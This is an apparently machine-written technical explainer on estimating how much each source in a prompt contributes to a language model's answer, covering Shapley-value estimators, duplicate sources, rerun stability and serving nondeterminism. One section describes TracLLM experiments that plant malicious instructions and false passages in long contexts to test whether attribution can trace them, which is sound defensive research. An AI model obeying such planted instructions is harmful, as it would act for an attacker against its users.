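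Because of the constraint, the scores always add up to the full effect of the context, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. In the mayor example, suppose the tool draws two subsets, A alone and C alone. Neither raises the logit, so the fit gives A and C scores of zero. The scores must add up to 6, so B gets all 6, although its Shapley value is 1.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the Shapley values, but could not prove that they are correct on average for a finite sample. They then derived an unbiased version, whose variance falls as $1/n$, and compared the two over 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset. Most of the error in both came from random variation. They recommend the original because it had almost no bias and much less variance. This evidence comes from tabular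 data, and a regression on ten or twenty subsets of a prompt could behave differently.

### Choosing better subsets

Covert and Lee also proposed running each sampled subset together with its complement, the subset of all the other sources. The equivalent for permutation sampling is to run each order forwards and backwards.

If sources interact only in pairs, as when two documents repeat the same fact, averaging a source's credit over one order and its reverse gives its exact Shapley value. In each order, the source's credit is its own effect plus its interactions with the sources before it. Reversing the order puts the other sources before it, so each interaction counts in exactly one of the two orders. The average therefore includes half of each interaction, which is the share the Shapley value assigns. Paired KernelSHAP is also exact in this case, once it has enough different pairs to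 determine the weights.

The mayor example also has a three-way interaction, because the benefit of having both A and C depends on whether B is present. Pairing an order with its reverse still reduces the error but no longer eliminates it. For C, the standard error is 2 with two independent orders and 1.4 with an order and its reverse. For A, it falls only from 1.6 to 1.4.

Pairing can also waste model calls. Suppose the model gives an answer only when at least two of three documents agree on it. The second document in any order then gets all the credit. It is also second in the reversed order, so the reversal adds no information. Two independent orders would have half the variance. In KernelSHAP, adding a subset's complement here likewise repeats an equation already in the fit. In the decomposition into single switches, pairs, triples and so on, pairing cancels the terms with an even number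 of switches and leaves the odd ones, so it reduces variance when the even terms contribute more of the variance than the odd terms.

Covert and Lee's theorem has a similar condition. It guarantees that pairing gives their unbiased version a tighter joint estimate of the scores, for the same number of model calls, only if a certain matrix computed from the subset values has no negative eigenvalues, which they note may not hold in general. In their experiments, pairing sped up convergence for both versions. *Shapley Values* (2025) adds that the errors of paired KernelSHAP are normally distributed when the sample is large.

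Another option is to change the sampling probabilities. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) draws subsets according to their leverage, a measure of how strongly one observation can influence a regression. For the Shapley regression, this makes every subset size equally likely. The paper proves that about

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta}+\frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}$$

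samples, times an unspecified constant, are enough for a fit whose squared error is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the best possible, with probability $1-\delta$. This grows far more slowly than $2^d$. It guarantees less when the sources interact strongly, because the best possible linear fit then has a large error itself. Nor does it help with short contexts. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a constant of one, ten sources would need over 2,000 samples, twice as many as there are subsets.

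Ye and Yoganarasimhan cite proofs that, when only the range of the subset values is known, no method can improve on permutation sampling's rate of convergence by more than a constant factor. Faster methods have to exploit some structure, such as weak three-way interactions or similar documents.

### The steadiest estimate was not the closest

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* measured both the variance and the accuracy of Shapley-value estimates on language model prompts. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues developed RAG-E, a framework that scores how much each retrieved document affects the probability of each token in a fixed response. To choose an estimator, they took 200 random queries from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, with five random passages each. Five passages have only 32 subsets, so the researchers could compute exact Shapley values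 as a reference.

They compared ordinary KernelSHAP with MCSHAP, which averages many KernelSHAP fits. MCSHAP first runs the model on a pool of $N$ different subsets, then repeatedly draws ten subsets from the pool and fits KernelSHAP to them. The refits need no further model calls, so 200 of them take little more compute than one. PMCSHAP does the same with pairs of complementary subsets. For each method, they measured the mean squared error against the exact values and the variance over ten repetitions.

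KernelSHAP with paired sampling had the lowest variance. PMCSHAP came closest to the exact values. Since

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

a method with less variance and more error must have a larger bias, which repetition doesn't reveal. A user who ran each method ten times and kept the one with the steadiest scores would have chosen the less accurate one. Randl and colleagues chose PMCSHAP, judging its variance low enough.

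The differences were tested with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-query differences between two methods' errors by size and checks whether one method has smaller errors more often, and by larger margins, than chance would explain. With a pool of 20 subsets, averaging at least 40 fits gave significantly smaller errors than a single KernelSHAP fit with the same kind of sampling. With 200 fits, the improvement was significant for pools of 15 to 25 subsets. This held for both MCSHAP, which uses ordinary sampling, and PMCSHAP, which uses paired sampling.

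Those pools contain between 47% and 78% of all 32 subsets of the five passages. With 20 subsets already run, 12 more model calls would have given the exact Shapley values. RAG-E's main experiments use ten documents and 100 subsets, less than a tenth of the 1,024 possible. The five-passage results therefore don't establish how accurate the ten-document scores are.

The pool itself also limits what averaging can achieve. For $M$ fits drawn from a random pool $P$, the variance of the averaged score is

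$$\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi \mid P]\big)+\frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\hat\phi \mid P)\big]$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the score from a single fit. More fits shrink the second term. The first term comes from which subsets entered the pool, and only more or better-chosen model calls reduce it. If no subset in the pool combines A with C and leaves out B, no amount of refitting can show that A and C are enough for the answer.

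Greater accuracy did not make the scores noticeably more faithful. Randl and colleagues removed context tokens in order of importance and measured how fast the output changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and the averaged versions performed about equally well.

### What exact values cost

Ye and Yoganarasimhan computed exact Shapley values for eight sources at a time. They wrote two queries for each of 24 Amazon products and had GPT-4o summarise the eight most relevant reviews for each query. GPT-4o then wrote a new summary for each of the 255 non-empty subsets of those reviews and graded each summary four times. The total cost was about $1.30 per query.

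They stored one averaged grade per subset and ran every estimator on the stored grades, so differences between runs came only from sampling. Storing the grades also helps because, as *llmSHAP* (2025) points out, the scores may not add up to the full effect if the model generates a new answer each time the same subset comes up.

The average Shapley value was 1.08 points on a ten-point scale. With small budgets, permutation sampling, a truncated version of it and KernelSHAP all had mean absolute errors above 0.4. Giving every review an equal share, which requires no sampling, had a lower error of 0.33, but its average percentage error was 158% because it gave far too much credit to reviews that contributed little. Over ten replications, estimates from both forms of permutation sampling varied widely, while those from KernelSHAP were steadier.

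Cluster Shapley, the paper's own method, groups reviews with similar text, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value equally among its members. Its error was 0.23 with about 2% of the full computation and 0.09 with 60%. With stored grades, it returns the same scores every time, so all of this error is bias. Beyond about 150 subsets, it was no more accurate than the sampling methods.

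MaxShapley (Patel et al.) avoids sampling by defining a subset's value for each key point of the answer as the highest support rating among its sources. With this simpler value, computing exact Shapley values requires only sorting the ratings. For ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, all three sources split the first 0.2 equally, the top two split the next 0.3, and the top source gets the last 0.5, so the scores are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72.

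With six sources per query and GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley used less than 6% of the tokens of a full calculation, which regenerates and grades an answer for every subset of the sources. Its rankings agreed fairly well with the full calculation on two datasets, with a Kendall correlation above 0.5, and moderately on a third. To reach the same agreement, KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens as MaxShapley on the first two datasets and four times as many on the third. KernelSHAP gets closer to the full calculation as it uses more tokens, but MaxShapley's remaining disagreement would persist because MaxShapley defines value differently.

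*TokenShapley* (2025) makes a similar trade-off by computing Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model, for which they have an efficient exact formula. It found the right source in all 500 examples of a key-value lookup task, though plain text matching can also do this.

### Five orders or twenty

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for long contexts, and even sampling a few orders takes a lot of computation. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted five copies of a malicious instruction in documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words, split into 100-word passages. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they ranked the passages by estimated Shapley value and counted how many of the top five contained part of an instruction.

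| Dataset | Precision with 5 orders | Precision with 20 orders |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| QMSum | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The target quantity is the same in both columns, so the low precision with five orders is mostly sampling error. If any one copy is enough to produce the malicious output, only the first copy in each order gets credit. A given copy has a 33% chance of never coming first in five orders, but only a 1% chance in twenty. The expected precision is therefore about 0.67 with five orders and 0.99 with twenty, close to the results. On MuSiQue, the extra orders raised the average time per response from 456 to 1,876 seconds.

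Wang and colleagues also planted false texts among 50 retrieved passages. Going from 10 to 20 orders raised precision from 0.82 to 0.89 on one dataset, from 0.75 to 0.78 on another and from 0.71 to 0.76 on the third. The smaller gains suggest that many of the remaining misses had a cause other than too few orders.

The paper's own method, TracLLM, divides the context into at most ten groups of passages, scores them, keeps the best five, splits each of those in half and repeats. On MuSiQue it reached a precision of 0.94 in 404 seconds. Instead of averaging all of a source's credits over orders, it averages only the highest 20%, then takes the maximum of that average and the scores from two other methods.

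Averaging only the highest credits helps find the documents responsible for an answer, but it no longer estimates a Shapley value. In the mayor example, with unlimited orders, averaging the top 20% of each document's credits would give A and B scores of 5 and C a score of 6, compared with Shapley values of 1, 1 and 4. All three documents would stand out clearly from irrelevant ones, but the scores would greatly understate how much more the answer depends on C than on A or B.

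## Why are scores for overlapping sources less stable?

Sources often repeat one another. For example, a company report may give a figure in a table and again in its summary, or a web search may return several pages with the same date. The effect of removing one copy then depends on whether another remains, which makes the copies' scores noisier and can make their ranking random.

### Two documents, one fact

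Suppose documents A and B both say that the bridge opened in 1931. Including either one raises the logit of the response by $a$, and adding the other has no further effect.

Leave-one-out gives both documents a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other copy in the context. These zeros are exact and the same on every rerun. The Shapley value gives each document $a/2$, since the document added first gets all the credit and each is added first in half of the orders. The best linear fit to uniform random ablations also gives each a weight of $a/2$, with an intercept of $a/4$.

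| Documents present | Rise in logit | Linear fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | a/4 | −a/4 |
| A only | a | 3a/4 | +a/4 |
| B only | a | 3a/4 | +a/4 |
| both | a | 5a/4 | −a/4 |

The fit is off by exactly $a/4$ in every case, so σ is $a/4$ and the formula 2σ/√n gives each weight a standard error of $a/(2\sqrt{n})$. With $a = 8$ and 32 ablations, each score is 4 with a standard error of about 0.7. Other sentences on the page would add to the error.

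Document A raises the logit only in ablations that drop document B, so A's score is about 8 times the share of ablations without B. If the coin flips keep A in 18 of the 32 ablations and B in 14, A scores about 4.5 and B about 3.5. The document that is kept more often by chance gets the higher score.

The two errors are independent, so the gap between the scores of these equal documents has a standard deviation of 1. Each document is equally likely to rank higher, whether the tool shows the order as a ranked list, a bar chart or shades of highlighting. More ablations shrink the gap but don't make the order more stable. With 3,200 ablations, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.1, and A still leads in about half of the runs. The order is more stable when sources overlap only partially. The target scores of sentences 7 and 12 on the original bridge page differ by 1, so with 32 ablations they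 would swap places in only about one run in thirty, and less often with more ablations.

Lasso can make a chance difference between two documents' scores look real. With 16 ablations, each score has a standard error of 1, so a gap between least-squares scores of 5 and 3 could easily be due to chance. If the two columns of coin flips are uncorrelated, a penalty that moves every weight 3 closer to zero leaves scores of 2 and 0, and only one document appears to matter. ContextCite's fixed penalty is far too weak to do this by itself, but on a long page with few ablations, chance correlations between the columns can have the same effect.

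Further copies reduce the scores, and the linear fit's scores fall fastest.

| Documents stating the fact | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit | Standard error of linear fit, 32 ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

When the context contains five copies of a fact, only one ablation in 32 removes all of them. The target score is then barely larger than its standard error, so all five copies could get scores that look like noise even if the fact decides the answer.

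### Interaction, not collinearity

In ordinary regression, similar inputs cause a different problem, called collinearity. In a study of house prices, for example, floor area and number of rooms rise together, so the regression has few cases from which to separate their effects. Duplicate documents do not cause collinearity in ContextCite, because the regression's inputs are the coin flips and not the texts. About a quarter of the ablations contain A without B and another quarter contain B without A, however similar the wording. Chance correlation between two columns of 32 coin flips typically adds only about 3% to the variance of a weight.

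The noise comes from the interaction between the documents. Suppose A and B instead gave different facts, each of which raised the logit by 4 whether or not the other was present. Their target scores would again both be 4, but a linear model would fit perfectly, and least squares would return exactly those scores on every run. The two sentences about Antarctica in the earlier example nearly fit this case. A standard check for collinearity in the ablation vectors would therefore not detect the problem duplicates cause.

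Running each random ablation together with its complement, as paired KernelSHAP does, reduces this noise and takes little compute. It removes the error when the context contains two copies of a source, and halves the error variance when it contains three.

A model's memory can also duplicate a source, and no ablation can remove it. With 64 ablations per claim, ContextCite's scores did not distinguish between claims that came from the passages and claims that came from memory (AUROC 0.507, bootstrap interval 0.413 to 0.605). Abbas and colleagues suggest that redundancy of both kinds explains this result.

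### Duplicates in real documents

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common duplicates are and how they affect attribution. They took questions about long PDFs whose evidence a benchmark had already located, and looked for other places that stated the same fact. They found such a copy for 19.5% of questions in their main sample, and for about half of those on financial reports. A language model did the annotation, and a check by two human reviewers suggested that it had missed some copies and that the true rate is closer to a third.

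Retrieval makes duplication more likely because it selects passages for their relevance to the same question. In a second benchmark, with 15 retrieved passages per question, more than one passage supported the same fact in 52% of questions.

Yuan and colleagues then ran ContextCite with 128 ablations on six-page extracts. When the fact appeared only once, the text block containing it ranked 2.7 on average. When a copy was present, the marked block ranked 13.0 and received about a third of the score. All the copies together received about as much as a single block did without duplication, which fits the arithmetic for two copies. But splitting the credit does not fully explain the fall in rank, since two copies with half the credit each should still take the top two places. Noise is a plausible contributor, because Yuan and colleagues found the block rankings only moderately stable between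 64 and 128 ablations, so they reported only averages.

The researchers also tested the answers directly by covering the marked evidence and having four models answer again. When the extract contained another copy of the evidence, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy, 20% to 53% did. A low leave-one-out score for one copy is therefore weak evidence that the answer did not depend on the fact.

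### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can have three desirable properties at once. Their setting is a class of models trained on the same kind of data, where each model $f$ gives input $j$ an importance $\varphi_j(f)$. A ranking is

- *faithful* to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$;
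- *stable* if it is the same for every model in the class;
- *complete* if it places one input above the other in every pair.

The main premise, called the *Rashomon property*, is that for any two inputs $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model in the class gives $j$ more importance and another gives $k$ more. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, this order is the same for every model. But a faithful ranking must put $k$ above $j$ for the second model, so a complete ranking can't be both stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

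The premise is the most substantive part of the result. Caraker and colleagues argue that ordinary training satisfies this premise when two inputs are correlated and the training procedure treats them symmetrically, because training then favours each input for half of the random seeds. They acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal. They also list ways to avoid the result, such as using a deterministic procedure that yields a single model.

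Context attribution normally concerns a single model with fixed weights, and the theorem does not carry over to ablations of such a model. Each source has one target quantity, and ranking the sources by it is faithful and stable. If two targets are exactly equal, any fixed tie-breaking rule, such as page order, makes the ranking complete without violating faithfulness.

The same proof works with "run" in place of "model". If two runs put A and B in opposite orders, no single complete ranking agrees with both. But this shows only that the estimates vary. Two ContextCite runs on the same response are noisy estimates of the same numbers, so averaging them brings the result closer to the target. Two trained models can rank the sources differently and each ranking can be correct for its model, so the original theorem becomes relevant when someone wants one ranking to hold for several models, or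 for a model before and after an update.

The paper's evidence mostly concerns retraining. On a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In a control experiment more relevant to context attribution, Caraker and colleagues fixed one small neural network and ran KernelSHAP 20 times, changing only the random sample of data that stands in for removed inputs. Of 435 pairs of inputs, 11% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, compared with 87% when they retrained the network each time. Using a sample four times as large reduced the share from 11% to 4%.

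That control shows that noise in a fixed model can be much smaller than variation between models, and that more computation reduces it. It doesn't show how large the noise is for duplicated text, because its inputs were measurements in a table. The network may also have learned to rely on one of two similar measurements, which would make their order easy to reproduce. The paper's language model experiments, which Caraker and colleagues call preliminary, compare attention weights across altered or retrained copies of DistilBERT.

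### Scoring copies together

If a tool keeps or removes A and B as a unit, their joint score is 8 by every method. This removes the interaction and the noise it caused. The user no longer learns how the credit divides between A and B, but that division was partly arbitrary. As Yuan and colleagues point out, covering A, B or both cannot show which one the model read.

Adding up the copies' separate scores is a weaker substitute. The linear fit's scores add up to 8 ± 1 for two copies, but the target total for five copies is only 2.5, which understates how much the answer depends on the fact. Shapley values estimated from random orders do better because the copies' credits add up to 8 in every order.

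The main difficulty in grouping copies is finding them. Yuan and colleagues automated this with a vision-language model. The model states the fact given in a marked region, a search collects other blocks that might repeat it, and the model checks each one. Covering all the blocks it accepted, rather than just one region, reduced the share of correct answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. This was 78% of the reduction from covering every annotated copy.

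The detector still missed many copies. Even after a reviewer gave it credit for finding copies that the original annotation had missed, it found only 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it flagged were correct. If the tool groups A and B but misses a third document with the same fact, the original problem returns, and the group and the third document each score 4 ± 0.7.

A simpler rule, covering every block that contains the key number or phrase, removed answers at least as effectively as the checked version. But it covered three times the area and changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of questions without copies, compared with 3.3% for the checked version. Numbers such as "41%" often recur with unrelated meanings.

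### Reporting ties

A tool can also keep separate scores without ranking sources that it can't distinguish. Caraker and colleagues average each input's importance over several trained models and treat two inputs as tied when the average gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. For a single language model, repeated runs with new ablations could replace the retrained models.

This costs either detail or computation. In the duplicated-fact example, a single run of 32 ablations could distinguish only gaps of about 2 or more, so documents with target scores of 4.5 and 3.5 would usually count as tied. Caraker and colleagues also give a formula for the number of repeats that puts a pair in the right order 95% of the time:

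$$M \approx \frac{2.71\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap in one run and Δ is the true gap. With $s = 1$, a true gap of 0.5 takes 11 runs, or 352 ablations. A gap of 0.1 takes 271 runs, or nearly 8,700 ablations. For exact duplicates no number is enough. A reported tie therefore means that the two sources were too close to separate with the ablations used, and they may still differ.

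### Fitting the interactions

The third remedy is to add a term to the surrogate model for having both documents present. The rise in the logit is then exactly

$$8v_A + 8v_B - 8v_Av_B$$

and the remainder is zero. The negative term identifies the documents as redundant. From this equation a tool can also compute the Shapley values, 4 and 4, without sampling error.

It is difficult to choose which interaction terms to include, because the relevant ones are not known in advance and a page of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs. Interactions are also harder to estimate than single scores. With the same remainder and number of uniform ablations, the standard error of a two-way interaction is twice that of a single weight, and each further source in the interaction doubles it.

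*SPEX* searches for the few large interactions without testing every combination. It chooses its ablations using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that the pattern of changes in the output reveals which sources interact. In one 128-sentence example with over 340,000 possible triples, it picked out the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. It can fail when many interactions matter.

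Butler and colleagues reduced the number of model calls about tenfold with ProxySPEX, which relies on the tendency of smaller groups within a strongly interacting group of inputs to have strong effects too. In their tests, when a group had one of the strongest interactions, over 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member were also among the strongest. Duplicates follow this pattern, since A and B each have an effect of their own as well as a joint one. Decision trees are well suited to finding such interactions because they add one input at a time.

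Any error in the fitted trees carries over into the scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which estimates this error from the sampled subsets and corrects for it. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the correction adds noise. The paper's bound on the correction's variance grows with the logarithm of the number of sources for single scores, in proportion to that number for pairs, and with its square for triples. The paper recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 sources, so on a long page a user may have to accept some bias to keep the interaction estimates stable.

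Interactions are also harder to read than a list of scores, and the SPEX paper says that going through them by hand can be slow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) says that the human annotations used to check SPEX list the relevant text but don't show how the pieces combine. Agreement with these annotations is therefore better evidence that SPEX finds the right sentences than that it correctly identifies which ones are redundant.

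## Does the ranking of sources repeat when the calculation is rerun?

Two identical sources swap places in about half of all reruns. For other pairs, the chance of a swap depends on the gap between their scores and the noise in each score. The apparent stability of the whole ranking also depends on how agreement is measured, and two common measures can produce very different values for the same pair of runs.

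### Measures of agreement

Suppose a tool scores eight sentences twice and returns these made-up numbers.

| Sentence | Score, run 1 | Score, run 2 | Rank, run 1 | Rank, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.1 | −0.1 | 5 | 7 |
| F | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6 | 3 |
| G | −0.1 | 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| H | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8 | 6 |

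*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Here it is 0.98. A and B determine nearly all of this result because their scores are much larger than the rest. The correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every score in run 2 would leave it at 0.98.

*Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so a move of five places counts the same whether the score changed by 5 or by 0.5. Here the correlation is only 0.38, because C drops from third place to last and F climbs from sixth to third.

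If the target scores of C to H are all zero, six of the eight places in the ranking are arbitrary, even though the scores repeat well.

*Top-k overlap* is the share of the top *k* sources that two runs have in common. It is 2/2 for the top two sentences and 2/3 for the top three, because C ranks third in one run and F in the other. A variant, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared sources by the number that appear in either list, which gives 2/4 for the top three. Both versions depend heavily on *k* but not on the order within the top *k*. A tool that always shows three sources will often fill the last place with a source that ranked there by chance.

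*Rank-biased overlap* avoids choosing a single *k*. As *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) describes it, the measure is a weighted average of the overlap at every depth:

$$\text{RBO} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} (1-p)\,p^{\,i-1} A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the share of the top $i$ sources that the runs have in common, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fall. With $p = 0.5$, the top two places get three quarters of the weight, and the example's score is 0.91. The measure also works for lists of different lengths that share only some items.

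A large $p$ makes the result hard to interpret on short lists. With $p = 0.9$, 43% of the weight lies beyond the eighth place, where two complete rankings of the same eight sentences always agree. A reversed order would therefore score 0.59, compared with 0.04 for $p = 0.5$.

Lasso also makes rankings harder to compare because it ties many sources at a score of exactly zero. Suppose there are eight sources, labelled A to H in page order. Run 1 gives non-zero scores only to A, B and C, and run 2 only to A, B and F, ranked in those orders. The Spearman correlation between the runs is 0.72 if tied sources share an average rank. It rises to 0.86 if the software breaks ties by page order, although neither run contains any evidence about the order of the tied sources. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) addresses the same problem for rank-biased overlap.

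### The chance of a swap

Take two sources with true scores of 2.0 and 1.6, and suppose their errors are independent and normal with standard error $s$. The gap between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. A single run puts the sources in the wrong order with probability

$$q = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Δ is the true gap, 0.4, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2q(1-q)$. The standard errors below are those of the earlier ten-source example with 32 and 256 ablations.

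| Standard error of each score | One run has the wrong order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (32 ablations) | 26% | 38% |
| 0.13 (256 ablations) | 1% | 3% |

Two runs can agree on the wrong order. With a standard error of 0.44, two runs agree 62% of the time, and in about one in nine of those cases the order is wrong.

In the ten-source example, the eight irrelevant sources all have a target of zero, so their 40,320 possible orders are about equally likely in any run, however many ablations it uses. Checking whether the whole ranking repeats is therefore rarely useful. It is more useful to check whether the top few sources repeat and whether the gap below them is large compared with the noise.

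### Five reruns of eleven models

Some of the noise remains even when the ablations are not drawn at random. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) isolated this noise in *Surrogate Fidelity* by repeating leave-one-out calculations, which involve no random draw. They needed to know how consistent each model's attributions were across repeated calculations to judge whether an open model's attributions can stand in for a closed model's.

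They used BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, and told each model to reply only "true" or "false". For each prompt they computed the log-odds

$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

from the probabilities of the first token of the reply, adding up nine spellings of each word. They then removed one segment at a time, usually a sentence, and took the change in $\ell$ as its score. There were 3,270 prompts with 27,516 segments in total. Each model went through all of them five times, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. No step involves sampling a response, so any difference between runs must come from the way the model was served.

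| Model | Pearson *r* between reruns | Spearman ρ between reruns | Pearson *r* with a run two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, run locally | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, hosted | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, hosted | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, hosted | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 0.953 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.935 |
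| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

The open models, which ran on the researchers' own hardware, gave exactly the same scores on every run. The two GPT models varied most. Their Spearman correlations are well below their Pearson correlations, which Chlenski and colleagues attribute to the many segments with scores near zero, whose order changes between runs, as in the eight-sentence example.

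GPT-4o's log-odds were more repeatable than its attribution scores, with a correlation between reruns of 0.992 compared with 0.953. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two noisy readings, so it has about twice the noise variance of a single reading. The real variation in these scores also tends to be smaller, so noise makes up a larger share of the total.

A correlation of 0.953 implies that noise accounts for 4.7% of the variance of the scores, so the standard error of a score is about 22% of the standard deviation of all the scores. Every score within a prompt uses the same reading of the full prompt, so its error cancels when two segments are compared. The noise in the difference between their scores is therefore also about 22% of the standard deviation. If this noise is normally distributed and equally large everywhere, two segments whose true scores differ by a fifth of a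 standard deviation would change order in about 29% of pairs of reruns.

These correlations pool segments from all prompts, so they don't directly measure how well the ranking repeats within one prompt. The segments also include the instructions and the question. Removing the question has a large effect that should be easy to reproduce, so the ranking of the passage sentences alone may repeat less well than the table suggests.

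### Missing labels

The hosted models returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely first tokens. When a model is almost certain that the answer is "true", every spelling of "false" can fall outside that list, and the log-odds are then undefined. If this happens for the full prompt, none of its segments can get a score.

Chlenski and colleagues left such cases out of the BoolQ comparisons. For GPT-4.1, as few as 73% of segments had scores in both runs. The model was most confident on the missing segments, so the 0.958 applies to its less certain answers.

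Filling in the missing values caused worse problems. When the researchers replaced each one with a value just beyond the most extreme observed for that model, 15% of GPT-4.1's segments got an invented score, and these accounted for 81% of the variance. The median agreement (squared correlation) between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. Open models have no missing labels, so their agreement with each other stayed at 0.399.

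Missing values would be more common for ordinary text. ContextCite needs the probability of every token in the original response under each ablation, and removing an important source can push those tokens far down the list of likely tokens. Many services return no log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, and got log-probabilities from 23% of those that responded.

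### How noise limits agreement with anything else

If a model's scores don't fully agree with their own rerun, no other set of scores can agree with them perfectly either. Chlenski and colleagues turn this into a ceiling. They treat each measured score as a reproducible signal plus independent noise. The correlation between two reruns of model $M$, written $\rho_M$, then equals the signal's share of the variance. (This is a Pearson correlation, despite the symbol.) The squared correlation between one run and any noise-free predictor is at most $\rho_M$, and for two noisy models $S$ and $T$

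$$r^2(S,T) \le \rho_S\,\rho_T$$

The ceiling on the squared correlation between GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's attributions is 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913. Across pairs of different models, the median squared correlation was 0.451, and dividing each pair's value by its ceiling raised the median to 0.455. Serving noise therefore explains almost none of the disagreement between models.

Averaging reruns raises the ceiling. Under the same assumptions, the average of $k$ reruns has a reliability of $k\rho_M/(1+(k-1)\rho_M)$, so averaging five would raise GPT-4o's reliability from 0.953 to 0.990. But any error that is the same in every rerun counts as signal in this formula. Gemini's five runs gave identical results, which implies a ceiling of 1, yet its scores from one session explained only 86% of the variance in its scores from two months earlier.

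### Why temperature zero does not make a hosted model deterministic

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and the answer should stay the same.

The underlying cause is the rounding described earlier, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives identical results down to the last bit, and that computing a model's next-token probabilities normally involves no step that depends on which GPU core finishes first. The common explanation that cores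 finish in an unpredictable order and so shuffle the additions is therefore mostly wrong.

The variation comes from batching, because a server's GPU programs divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can do a complete sum for one request. In a small batch that would leave cores idle, so several cores each add up part of a sum and then combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The server would return the same numbers for the same batch, but a user can't control the batch because it depends on other users' requests.

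The way the server handles a single prompt can also affect the scores. It may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same opening. With standard software, either can change the order of additions. Ablated prompts often share their opening with the full prompt, so scores could differ slightly if more stored results are reused in the rerun than in the first run.

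Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". All 1,000 answers were identical when the lab used GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In a speed test with a smaller model, these programs took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26.

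Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a seed makes the random choice of tokens repeatable but has no effect on the arithmetic behind their probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *LLM-42* (2026) adds that small differences carry over from one layer of the model to the next and from one token to the next. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described answers at temperature zero that depend on whether a prompt runs alone or in a batch.

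### How serving noise enters a score

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured serving noise in individual token probabilities. They ran prompts 50 times in each setting, in batches of 2 to 16 where the other requests varied. The noise was similar in size across models and GPU types and grew with batch size. For about 90% of the token probabilities they tracked, the highest and lowest values over the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1%, the difference reached 5 percentage points.

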